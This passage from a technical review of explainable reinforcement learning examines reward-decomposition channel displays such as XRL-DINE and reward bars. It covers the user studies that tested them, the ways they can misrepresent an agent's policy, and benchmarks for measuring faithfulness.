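| Costs | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Total | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Keeping the current servers saves money immediately, while the benefits of adding a server come later. An engineer who thinks the agent is too short-sighted might therefore raise the discount factor before changing the weight on costs.

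### Putting the results into words

Breaking an explanation down by input, channel and time step produces more numbers than most people want to read, so some researchers use language models to select and describe them. With GPT-4.1, *TalkToAgent* chose the right explanation tool for 96.7% of users' questions. This figure measures how often the system interpreted the question correctly and doesn't cover the accuracy of its written answers.

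In a master's thesis at the University of Malta, *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading*, Portelli (2026) used language models to explain agents that trade shares. One step is called "reward decomposition", but the agents have only one reward, the daily return after trading costs. Portelli calculated how much each market indicator influenced the agents' decisions, then used a regression to relate these influences to average returns over 60 days. The regression shows which influences tended to accompany high returns, but it doesn't split the reward into goals or show what an agent expected from buying instead of selling.

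The part on narration is more relevant to channel displays. Portelli gave three language models the facts about 144 trading decisions and a list of the indicators they could mention for each one. On average, between 0.8% and 43.5% of the models' mentions were not on the list, depending on the model, the intended reader and the prompt. GPT-4o had the lowest rate when writing for experts from a prompt without examples, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest when writing for novices from a prompt that asked for counterfactuals.

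As Portelli points out, a text can keep to the list and still get the size, direction or cause of an effect wrong. A sentence saying that the web service kept its servers to improve satisfaction would pass a check against the list, although adding one scored higher on satisfaction.

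## How well people understand the displays

A reader can draw a false conclusion from an accurate chart, for example by assuming that the largest colour in a column is the reason for the choice. Few researchers have tested people to find out how often they make such mistakes. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), only 16 of which included a user study.

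### Engineers with the XRL-DINE dashboard

Metzger and colleagues tested the XRL-DINE dashboard in early 2023 with 54 people, of whom 82% were students or researchers and 11% worked in industry. An online questionnaire introduced the simulated web application, the agent's goals and the typical effects of its actions. Participants then explored 21 time steps in the interactive dashboard and answered eight single-choice questions. The researchers withheld the reward function because its weights would have shown which goal counted most.

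Some questions were about why the service was in a particular state. To answer them, participants had to distinguish decisions that changed the system from decisions to leave it alone. Other questions were about why the agent had made one decision instead of another, and how certain it was. The rest were about which goal the agent was pursuing and which goals the alternatives would have served.

On average, participants answered 76% of the eight questions correctly, while random guessing would average 21%. A third of the participants got all eight right.

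| Task | Correct answers (of 54) | Share correct | Average time (min:sec) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35 | 65% | 2:00 |
| 2 | 49 | 91% | 0:56 |
| 3 | 51 | 94% | 0:47 |
| 4 | 33 | 61% | 1:59 |
| 5 | 34 | 63% | 1:30 |
| 6 | 43 | 80% | 1:05 |
| 7 | 37 | 69% | 0:46 |
| 8 | 45 | 83% | 1:16 |

Tasks 4 and 5, which had the lowest scores, were about why the agent preferred one action to another. Dominance charts are meant to show this, so the low scores are a little discouraging. But only two more people solved task 1 than task 4, so comparing actions may not be much harder than the other skills.

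Metzger and colleagues also misstated how long people took. They calculated 0.67 correct answers per minute and concluded that each correct answer took about two thirds of a minute, but it actually took 1/0.67, or about 1.5 minutes.

Before the tasks, participants answered control questions about the agent's goals, its actions and what each part of the dashboard shows. Only 22 of the 54 got them all right. Those 22 solved 82% of the tasks, though they may simply have been more careful readers. The other 32 had misunderstood something in the introduction, even though the text stayed available throughout. The researchers also excluded 23 unfinished questionnaires. If some of those people gave up because the dashboard confused them, the 76% is too high.

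#### The missing control group

The 2023 study had no group without the dashboard. Metzger and colleagues argued that the comparison would be unfair because people without XRL-DINE could realistically solve the tasks only by guessing.

This is a reasonable argument for questions about channel values, which nobody can work out by watching the servers. It is weaker for questions about the state of the service, because a plain list of the agent's actions would help with those. Participants had also read about the typical effects of each action, so they could have ruled out some answers by common sense. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline, and a better one would be the scores of a second group shown the same graphs of states, rewards and actions without the dominance charts and disagreement flags.

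The 2024 journal version by Metzger and colleagues did include a control group. Only some of the 73 software engineers who took part had access to XRL-DINE. The researchers also examined how confident participants were in their answers and how they used the dashboard. This design can measure the effect of the dashboard as a whole but not that of the dominance charts alone, because everyone who had the charts also had the flags and the graphs. In the 2023 paper, the researchers had suggested comparing the separate displays in later work.

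Participants in the 2023 study also rated the dashboard. Of their answers about its usefulness, 64% were positive and 15% negative. Their answers about ease of use were less favorable, with 53% positive and 28% negative, and several people criticized the visual design. One of the researchers had contacted all the participants personally, which may have raised the ratings.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

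Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars separately from another kind of explanation in 2019. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University and excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects on a map each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

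One group saw reward bars, which showed the agent's channel values for six types of reward under each possible attack. A second group saw saliency maps, which highlighted the features of the game map that most affected those values. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score.

At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's next attack and saw the explanation only afterwards. Their predictions therefore depended on what they had learned from earlier explanations, which is a harder test than reading a chart of the current decision. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic concepts, including that the agent tries to maximize its score.

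#### What people learned about the agent

People who saw both displays wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one of every 200 studies). People who saw only one of the displays did not. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars, with or without maps, with everyone who hadn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of an effect (p = 0.086).

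These figures may be slightly too favorable. The researchers assigned the displays to whole lab sessions, but their statistical tests treated every participant as independent. If people in the same session had something in common, such as a clearer tutorial, the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

The bars were most helpful for understanding what the agent was trying to do. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximized its score, 36 had seen the bars. The maps seemed to help people notice changes in behaviour. Of the 15 who wrote that the agent acted differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen the maps.

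The bars also exposed a fault in the agent's learning. They often showed large expected losses from damage to allies, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent seemed never to attack an ally if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the learning rule, a form of SARSA called drSARSA, which had left losses from random attacks during training in the agent's values. The fault made almost no difference in CliffWorld, but here its effect was large enough for non-experts to see. Eight participants pointed out the agent's "paranoia", and all of them had seen the bars, though they were only about one in eight of those who had.

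#### Predictions and the cost of showing everything

No display gave the best predictions at every decision point. At four of the points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so an explanation was hardly necessary. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At one of these two, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues think these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

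The bars seemed to help when the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of an enemy tank threatening an ally. About three quarters of participants got this choice wrong, but two thirds of those who got it right had seen the bars. One of them reasoned that destroying the fort would earn more points than destroying the tank, and the bars allow this kind of comparison between actions.

At three decision points, the people who saw both displays made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. At one of these points, a control participant correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who saw both displays predicted the wrong target after trying to weigh the agent's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health.

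Showing both bars and maps also added more time at every decision point than the sum of what each display added alone. People with both displays ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer follow-up, described the mental effort as disproportionately high.

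The amount of information may explain this. Four attacks and six reward types give 24 bars, and the researchers computed five saliency maps for each bar, so a single decision could have up to 120 maps. They suggested providing explanations on demand, so that people who already understand a decision don't have to read them.

### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues combined reward bars with a summary of how the agent behaves across several situations. They recruited participants online and kept 127 for a study of highway driving and 159 for a study of Ms. Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, participants judged which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent.

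Each participant saw eight situations per agent in the highway study or five in Ms. Pac-Man. For two of the four groups, an existing method called HIGHLIGHTS picked situations where the choice of action greatly affected the expected reward. The other two groups saw situations drawn at random from the agent's experience. In each pair, one group saw reward bars with a still image, and the other saw short videos without bars.

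In both studies, the groups with bars judged the agents' priorities significantly better than the groups without them. HIGHLIGHTS videos were better than random videos only in Ms. Pac-Man. For people who already had bars, choosing the situations with HIGHLIGHTS didn't significantly improve overall results, but it may have helped when two rewards were close in importance. The table shows how often people identified the right priority in two such cases.

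| Correct judgement | Bars, HIGHLIGHTS | Bars, random | Videos, HIGHLIGHTS | Videos, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speeding up matters more than changing lanes | 55% | 44% | 26% | 18% |
| Eating blue ghosts matters more than eating normal pills | 31% | 20% | 30% | 12% |

In the Ms. Pac-Man case, nobody did much better than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The agent's values for ghosts and normal pills were almost the same, so people who saw two bars of similar height may reasonably have answered that the agent was indifferent.

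The task was also well suited to reward bars, as the researchers acknowledge. They had decided what the Ms. Pac-Man agents preferred by observing the agents' action values and behaviour over several full games. The bars showed the same kind of values, so participants could often answer correctly by picking the tallest bar. One participant did much the same, explaining that "Eating ghosts was a minor section on the graph".

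People don't need accurate channel values to succeed at this task either. The agents learned with HRA, which can inflate channel values. In the highway study, the intended answers followed from the sizes of the rewards, such as 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Bars that exaggerated all the future rewards could still have led people to the correct order.

#### Adding the outcome of another action

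Another way to supplement reward bars is to show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) introduced COViz, which does this, and tested it in two studies in which people identified agents' preferences. People with either reward bars or COViz did better than guessing, and people with both did significantly better than people with only one. But when the situations were chosen by how often they occurred, people with only one display did not always do better than guessing.

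Combining displays worked better here than it did for some predictions in the strategy game. This may be because seeing the outcome of another action helps people interpret the bars, whereas saliency maps give them separate information to remember. The tasks also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

People may know an agent's priorities and still not be able to use the agent well. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants saw game images altered so that an agent would choose a different action. The images helped them understand the agents' strategies better, but didn't help them choose the right agent for a particular task. Similarly, someone who can rank the web service's goals might still choose the wrong weights for a busy weekend.

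### Explanations in words

Metzger and colleagues compared XRL-DINE with four requirements for good explanations, drawn from research in several disciplines. Explanations should contrast what happened with an alternative, select what is relevant, give true causes and take the form of a conversation. They judged that XRL-DINE met the first two but not yet the others, and suggested using a language model to add conversation.

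Metzger, Bartel and Laufer then built Chat4XAI, a chatbot that turns XRL-DINE's data into text, and described it in *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023). Chat4XAI sends the user's question to OpenAI's ChatGPT with specially designed instructions, rather than relying on a prepared list of questions and answers as older dialogue systems did. The aim was to help developers and users understand a system's decisions through dialogue, according to *Chat4XAI Explains Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions* (2023), an announcement by the researchers' institute, paluno.

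The researchers evaluated the chatbot's fidelity and stability on an example adaptive service. Fidelity generally means that an explanation matches the decision process it describes, and stability means that repeated or similar questions get consistent answers. Neither measures whether a person understands the agent better after reading the text. The results also depend on the language models available in 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

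An explanation can match XRL-DINE's data closely and still be wrong about the decision, because the dominant channel in the data may not be the one that determined the action. A useful test would be to ask readers what the web service's agent would do if costs no longer mattered, then compare their answers with the channel values.

In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied reward decomposition to meaningful robot actions instead of individual joint movements. They turned the results into charts and text, and also gave them to language models that could answer questions. The researchers say the explanations are easy for people to understand, and support their approach with an analysis of two robot tasks.

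*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) proposes a framework for systematically measuring the quality of written explanations. Such measurements make it easier to compare many explanations, but a person can still misread one that scores well.

### Confidence without understanding

In 2025, Towers and colleagues compared four explanation methods by asking people to identify an agent's goal. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants answered four questions per method, and random guessing would give 25% accuracy. Participants also rated how easy each method made it to identify the goal, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy).

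| What participants saw | Correct answers | Average ease rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 |
| Text and a chart of the rewards expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 |
| A description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.06 |
| A saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 |

The reward chart is the closest of the four to a channel display, but it split the total reward by time step rather than by goal. Most of its success came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it from the sign alone. For the other three goals, average accuracy was about 30%, only slightly better than guessing.

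A chart of reward channels would make this test too easy. The agent that ate dots was rewarded only for dots, so its chart would have a single bar labelled "dots". A fair version would need agents that all receive the same kinds of reward with different weights, as in the studies by Septon and colleagues.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Very confident answers based on the description of the next action were right only 20.8% of the time, compared with 28.6% for unconfident ones. Confidence was more informative for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31.2% for unconfident answers to 60.3% for very confident ones. The reward chart had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest rating for ease, perhaps because participants needed some idea of what a reward is to understand it.

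Some of this may be due to the survey. Several participants said the instructions or explanations confused them, and the researchers would add attention checks if they ran it again. But other studies also found that people's opinions of an explanation didn't match its effect. In the highway study by Septon and colleagues, reward bars improved people's answers without raising their confidence or satisfaction. In *GANterfactual-RL*, people disliked the altered images that had helped them. So the favorable ratings for XRL-DINE help show whether engineers would want to use the dashboard, but not whether they would read it correctly.

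### The largest bar and the decisive channel

None of these studies tested whether people mistake the largest bar for the decisive channel. Septon and colleagues asked about an agent's general priorities, for which a large bar is often a good clue. Metzger and colleagues asked which goal the agent was pursuing, but an engineer could name the agent's main goal correctly without knowing which channel was decisive for a particular action. Anderson and colleagues came closest because they asked participants to predict actions, but the participants made their predictions before seeing the bars.

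The small web service could provide a direct test. Participants would see the relative chart for the original decision and answer the question, "Which channel would change the agent's choice if the agent ignored it for this step?" The correct answer is costs, but anyone who picked the largest colour in the Keep column would answer satisfaction. Participants would then answer the same question about the heavy surge, when the agent adds a server. There, satisfaction has the largest colour and is also the correct answer, because without it the agent would remove a server. People who got only the surge right would probably be judging by size.

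A second group could answer the same questions with a reward difference explanation (RDX). The RDX should make the role of penalties easier to see, but readers would have to choose the right alternative action to compare, which might cause new mistakes.

Such a study would need more people per group than most of those above. If half of the readers answered correctly with the relative chart and 70% with the RDX, researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The groups in the studies by Anderson and colleagues and Septon and colleagues had only about 30 to 40 people each, so these studies could have missed even a fairly large difference between two displays.

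## Where channel displays fail as explanations of a learned policy

A person can read every bar of a dominance chart correctly and still misunderstand the agent, because the bars depend on how the designer divided the reward and on estimates that may be wrong. Many agents also choose actions with a different network from the one that produces those estimates.

### The split is a choice

Suppose the designer of the small web service had recorded 1.0 of the reward that follows Keep as revenue instead of satisfaction. Keep's satisfaction value would fall from 20.0 to 19.0, and its revenue value would rise from 9.0 to 10.0. Every total would stay the same, so the agent would behave exactly as before, but the explanations would change:

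| | Original split | After moving 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction's share of the Keep column | 57% | 21% |
| Revenue's share | 14% | 50% |
| Costs' share | 29% | 29% |
| Revenue, Keep minus Add | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| MSX⁺ for Keep against Add | Costs | Costs and revenue |
| Decisive channels | Costs | Costs and revenue |

Revenue now dominates the chart and has changed from a reason to add a server into a reason not to add one. The RDX and the removal test don't need a baseline, but their results still depend on how the reward is split into components.

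Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, give the example of a split in which every channel gets an equal part of the reward. Each column of a dominance chart would then consist of equal segments, whatever the agent had learned. Grimm and Singh proposed choosing a split whose rewards an agent can collect independently. Their measure, averaged over states, is

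$$J = \sum_i U_i^{\pi_i^*}(s) - \sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{\pi_j^*}(s)$$

where $U_i^{\pi_j^*}$ is the amount of reward $i$ that an agent can expect if it pursues only reward $j$. A good split has a high first sum, because each reward is worth pursuing, and a low second sum, because pursuing one doesn't bring in the others.

In a test on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner, a network that learns to split rewards into channels gave each corner its own channel when it had four. With three, the two top corners shared a channel, and with two, each channel covered half of the grid. By choosing the number of channels, the designer therefore still determines which rewards share a bar. The criterion for splitting rewards can also merge goals that people want to keep apart. For example, a web service that pursues only satisfaction still earns revenue from every request, so the criterion would disfavor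 separating satisfaction from revenue.

In *TalkToAgent*, a language model splits the reward function into components and names them. The prompt offers the model a "great reward" for decomposing the function correctly, but there is no single correct decomposition. A program can check whether the components add up to the original reward, but both splits in the table would pass.

One defence of channel displays is that designers rarely choose among these splits arbitrarily. The costs channel is the number of servers multiplied by their price, which an accountant could check against the bill. If revenue means money received, moving 1.0 of satisfaction into it would make the channel's predictions disagree with the accounts. Channels that the designer fixes before training and ties to measurable quantities therefore have a meaning that the mathematics alone doesn't give them.

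This defence doesn't cover rewards that measure nothing outside the training process. In SWIM, the penalty for changing the system is neither satisfaction nor revenue, but Feit and colleagues applied it to all the channels. Suppose the small web service's values for Add already include such a penalty of 0.1 in each channel. The penalties total 0.3, which is Keep's entire lead. An engineer can't see the penalty in the original chart, but a separate channel for it would show that the two actions would otherwise tie.

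### Channels that depend on one another

Feit and colleagues warn that explanations become hard to understand when channels depend directly on each other or the designer can't separate them clearly. In a real web service, slow pages may drive visitors away, so revenue would depend partly on speed.

Suppose that 0.2 of Add's 0.3 advantage in revenue comes from visitors who would have left if pages were slower. Faster pages then contribute 0.4 in favor of adding a server, 0.2 through satisfaction and 0.2 through revenue. The RDX is correct to show only 0.2 under satisfaction, because each channel contains the rewards the designer recorded there, whatever their cause. But a reader who takes the satisfaction bar as the full value of speed would underestimate that value by half.

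The same dependence limits what removing a channel can show. An agent that ignored satisfaction would still be rewarded for keeping pages fast, because slow pages would reduce revenue. To find out how much speed matters to the agent, an engineer would have to change the environment and learn new values there. The changed environment might, for instance, simulate visitors who never leave.

### Expected rewards and observed rewards

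Channel values are predictions. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that they "represent an agent's beliefs, not ground truth". If the web service's agent greatly underestimated the price of a server, the chart would correctly show why the agent kept adding servers but would understate their cost.

Predictions are likely to be worst for actions that the agent rarely tries, and these actions often set the baseline of the relative chart. If the agent had wrongly learned a satisfaction value of 16.4 for Remove instead of 18.4, satisfaction's share of the Keep column would rise from 57% to 75%, but the agent's choice and the comparison with Add would not change. A greedy agent may never correct such an error, because it doesn't remove a server while another action has a higher predicted value.

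Even without a systematic mistake, the baseline will usually be too low, because the chart subtracts the lowest estimate in each channel, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to have a negative error. SWIM has five actions. If all five were equally good for a channel, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest would on average be about 0.12 below the true value. The average column would then show about 0.12 of dominance for that channel, when the true dominance is zero.

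The best reply is to check the predictions against what happens. After an episode that ends at time $T$, an engineer can calculate the return that each channel really produced from time $t$ on:

$$G_{c,t} = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k\, r_{c,t+k}$$

MacGlashan and colleagues used this comparison to find that Lunar Lander's observations did not show how soon the delayed landing reward would come. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth 60.5 at 50 steps away and 90.4 at 10 steps away, but the network had to give the same prediction for both because its observations were identical. More training could not have fixed this, but adding a timer did.

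A recorded episode provides returns only for the actions the agent took. To check the value of a rejected action, an engineer has to force the agent to take it once and then let the policy continue, as CrystalBox does in a simulator. On a live web service, testing the Remove action this way could slow down the site for real visitors. Single returns are also noisy, so the engineer would have to repeat the test many times.

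Accurate predictions don't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Faithfulness requires that the values had something to do with the choice.

### When another network chooses the action

In a greedy agent that learns by drQ, the component values certainly contribute to the choice of action, even when they are wrong. A large enough change to one value would change the action.

An actor-critic agent uses its critic during training, but afterwards the actor picks actions by itself. In SAC-D, every update moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly, so the chart describes the values that shaped the actor. But the actor is a separate network that learns in small steps, and it may lag behind the critic in some states. MacGlashan and colleagues calculate influence from the slope of the critic's values around the actor's choice, which shows how each channel would push the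 actor next, not how the actor arrived at its present action.

The link is weaker in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm whose critic predicts only the value of each state. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, PPO compares the reward that followed an action with the critic's prediction, because without a baseline a reward of 10 could be good or bad. It then adjusts the actor, limiting how far the policy can change. Splitting this critic by channel would not produce separate values for Keep and Add to compare. An additional critic trained to predict action values could supply those numbers, but the actor would not have learned from them. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less informative about decisions when an algorithm trains its policy on observed returns.

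Some algorithms, such as GRPO, have no critic at all, and Feit and colleagues rule out XRL-DINE for policy-based algorithms in general.

An actor and its critic can learn different goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The actor had learned to move right, but the critic had learned to assign a high value to a location, so the critic's values would have been a poor guide to the actor's behavior.

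One way to measure the gap is to borrow the fidelity score that *ReShap* uses for simplified copies of a policy, which is the share of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action. For a channel display, the copy would take the action with the highest total, and the original would be the actor, whose choice is $a_{\text{actor}}(s)$:

$$F = \frac{\text{number of states where } a_{\text{actor}}(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_c Q_c(s,a)}{\text{number of states tested}}$$

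A greedy agent scores 100% by construction. For an actor-critic agent with few actions, a low score would mean the chart describes preferences the actor doesn't follow.

The two policies can have a high overall agreement score and still disagree on many of the hard decisions. For example, if nine out of ten decisions are easy and the policies agree on all of them, a score of 95% means they disagree on half of the hard ones. An engineer is most likely to open the chart for these hard decisions.

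### The cues behind an estimate

Even if the CoinRun actor had followed its critic perfectly, a channel display would have missed the problem. The game has only one reward, so the display would have a single channel, labelled "coin", and that channel would account for all the support for every action, including running past the coin. A channel value shows which reward the agent expects, but not what in the agent's observations led it to expect that reward.

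Langosco and colleagues found similar failures with other cues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. In mazes where it didn't have to pass through the red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. In another game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent still tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. An engineer who saw a large "chest" bar next to a move towards another key would probably think that the agent needed the key.

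In the web service, if every surge during training came in the evening and the agent could see the clock, it might similarly learn to add servers at six o'clock instead of when requests increase. The satisfaction bar would look the same whichever rule the agent had learned, until a surge came at a different time, such as noon.

Saliency maps and SHAP values for each channel can help by showing which inputs affect a prediction. Comparing predicted and observed returns can also reveal a false cue, but only if the test separates the cue from the reward. In the original CoinRun levels, a critic that predicts a coin at the end of the level looks accurate. If the coin is moved, the critic could still predict a large reward that the agent never collects. The engineer has to suspect the cue before designing such a test. More varied training makes this less necessary. Langosco and colleagues found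 that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

### Slow servers and other agents

In SWIM, a new server has to boot before it can answer requests, but lowering the dimmer speeds up the site immediately. Feit and colleagues suggest that the agent might favour the dimmer for this reason, and that such timing differences can make explanations harder to interpret.

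The delay itself should reduce the value of adding a server only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.98 and a boot time of five steps, the later benefits keep about 90% of their value. The bigger problem is that the dashboard shows the decision and its benefit in different places. If the agent adds a server at step 14 and the server starts working at step 17, the satisfaction reward rises at a step where the agent did nothing. The relative chart for step 17 hardly reflects the new server, because the server raises the value of every action and the subtraction removes whatever the actions have in common. An engineer who wants to know why satisfaction rose has to go back to the chart for step 14. Splitting that chart's values by time step would help, since it would show that the agent expected the benefit later.

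SWIM may also have a milder version of the landing problem. The state variables on the dashboard show whether a server is booting, but not how much boot time remains. Unless the agent can infer the remaining time from other variables, its satisfaction values will average over cases where the server is ready at the next step and cases where it takes several more.

Other learning agents cause a different problem, which XRL-DINE doesn't address. Suppose two web services, each with its own agent, share a limited pool of servers. The first agent's estimate of 20.2 for satisfaction from Add depends on how often the second agent takes the last free server. If the second agent learns to reserve servers earlier, that estimate becomes outdated, even though the first service's traffic and reward function haven't changed. The chart would show a change in satisfaction but wouldn't indicate that another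 agent had caused it.

An engineer could learn separate values for each of several likely policies of the other agent and compare the charts. This is practical for one other agent with three likely policies, but five such agents would have 243 combinations of policies.

### Testing whether a display is faithful

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour for a particular input. It studies explanations that assign importance to input features and proves that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

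Two of these criteria are easy to adapt to reward channels. Sufficiency measures how much support for the decision drops when only the part named in the explanation is kept, so a low score is good. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when that part is removed, so a high score is good. For the web service, support for Keep is its lead over the best alternative, and that lead is 0.3 when all channels count. The table shows the scores for three explanations that each name a single channel.

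| Channel named | Lead with only this channel | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Lead without this channel | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Revenue | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Costs | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

Satisfaction is a slightly better explanation than costs when judged by sufficiency, but a much worse one when judged by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures disagree because the general idea of faithfulness leaves some choices open, above all what the explanation is taken to mean about the model. Someone who reads that the agent kept its servers "because of satisfaction" will probably conclude that it would have acted differently without the satisfaction component. Comprehensiveness tests this conclusion, and satisfaction fails the test because Keep still has the highest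 value when satisfaction is removed.

Channels are easier to test by removal than input features are, because leaving one channel out of a sum doesn't change the network's input. Deleting words or pixels can produce an input unlike anything the model has seen, so its response may be meaningless.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) reports that researchers often measure an explanation's fidelity by the agent's performance. They remove the features, states or data that the explanation marks as critical and check how much worse the agent does. Removing the parts that a good explanation marks as unimportant should make little difference. For a display of single decisions, it makes more sense to count how often removing the dominant channel changes the choice. If we instead ran the web service for a day without its dominant channel, the result would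 be hard to interpret, because ignoring satisfaction could ruin the service through a few terrible decisions, even if costs had decided most of the others.

Published work on channel displays doesn't appear to include such a count or to measure how often an actor agrees with its own critic. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested accuracy by comparing learned channel values with exact ones in CliffWorld. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it by comparing predictions with observed returns, as did CrystalBox. Anderson and colleagues measured what readers learned from the displays by having them predict an agent's attacks.

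The wider field has similar gaps. Saulières found that only 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning compared their explanations with those of another method. One benchmark measures fidelity, stability and computing time, but only for methods that rate the importance of features.

Language models now make some of these tests easier to run. In a benchmark from *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model reads an explanation of an agent that plays Crafter, an open-world game, and predicts what the agent will do in a state that the explanation didn't cover. The benchmark's four tools include SHAP and direct editing of the state, but none of them splits the reward into components.

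Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, do plan to include reward decomposition. In their proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, a language model that writes code receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method. It can use the method as often as its budget allows before it submits a repaired agent. If $P$ stands for an agent's performance, the repair score, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is

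$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

The researchers will subtract the score that the same model achieves without any explanation method, so a method gets credit only for what it adds. They published the design in August 2026, before running it. A good score would show that channel values help a language model repair agents, but the values may not help human engineers do the same.

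Rachum and colleagues predict that for at least one fault, some method will lead to worse repairs than no explanation at all, because it confidently reports a symptom that is true but isn't the cause. One of their planned faults shows how a channel chart could do this. On a small grid, a large treasure is worth 10 and a small one 1, but the agent has a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. If the large treasure is five steps away and the small one two, their channel values are about 0.02 and 0.09. The chart would correctly show that the small treasure dominates, and a reader might respond by raising the reward for the large one. If collecting either treasure ended the episode, the agent would prefer the large treasure only once its reward exceeded 37, and the discount factor would still be wrong.
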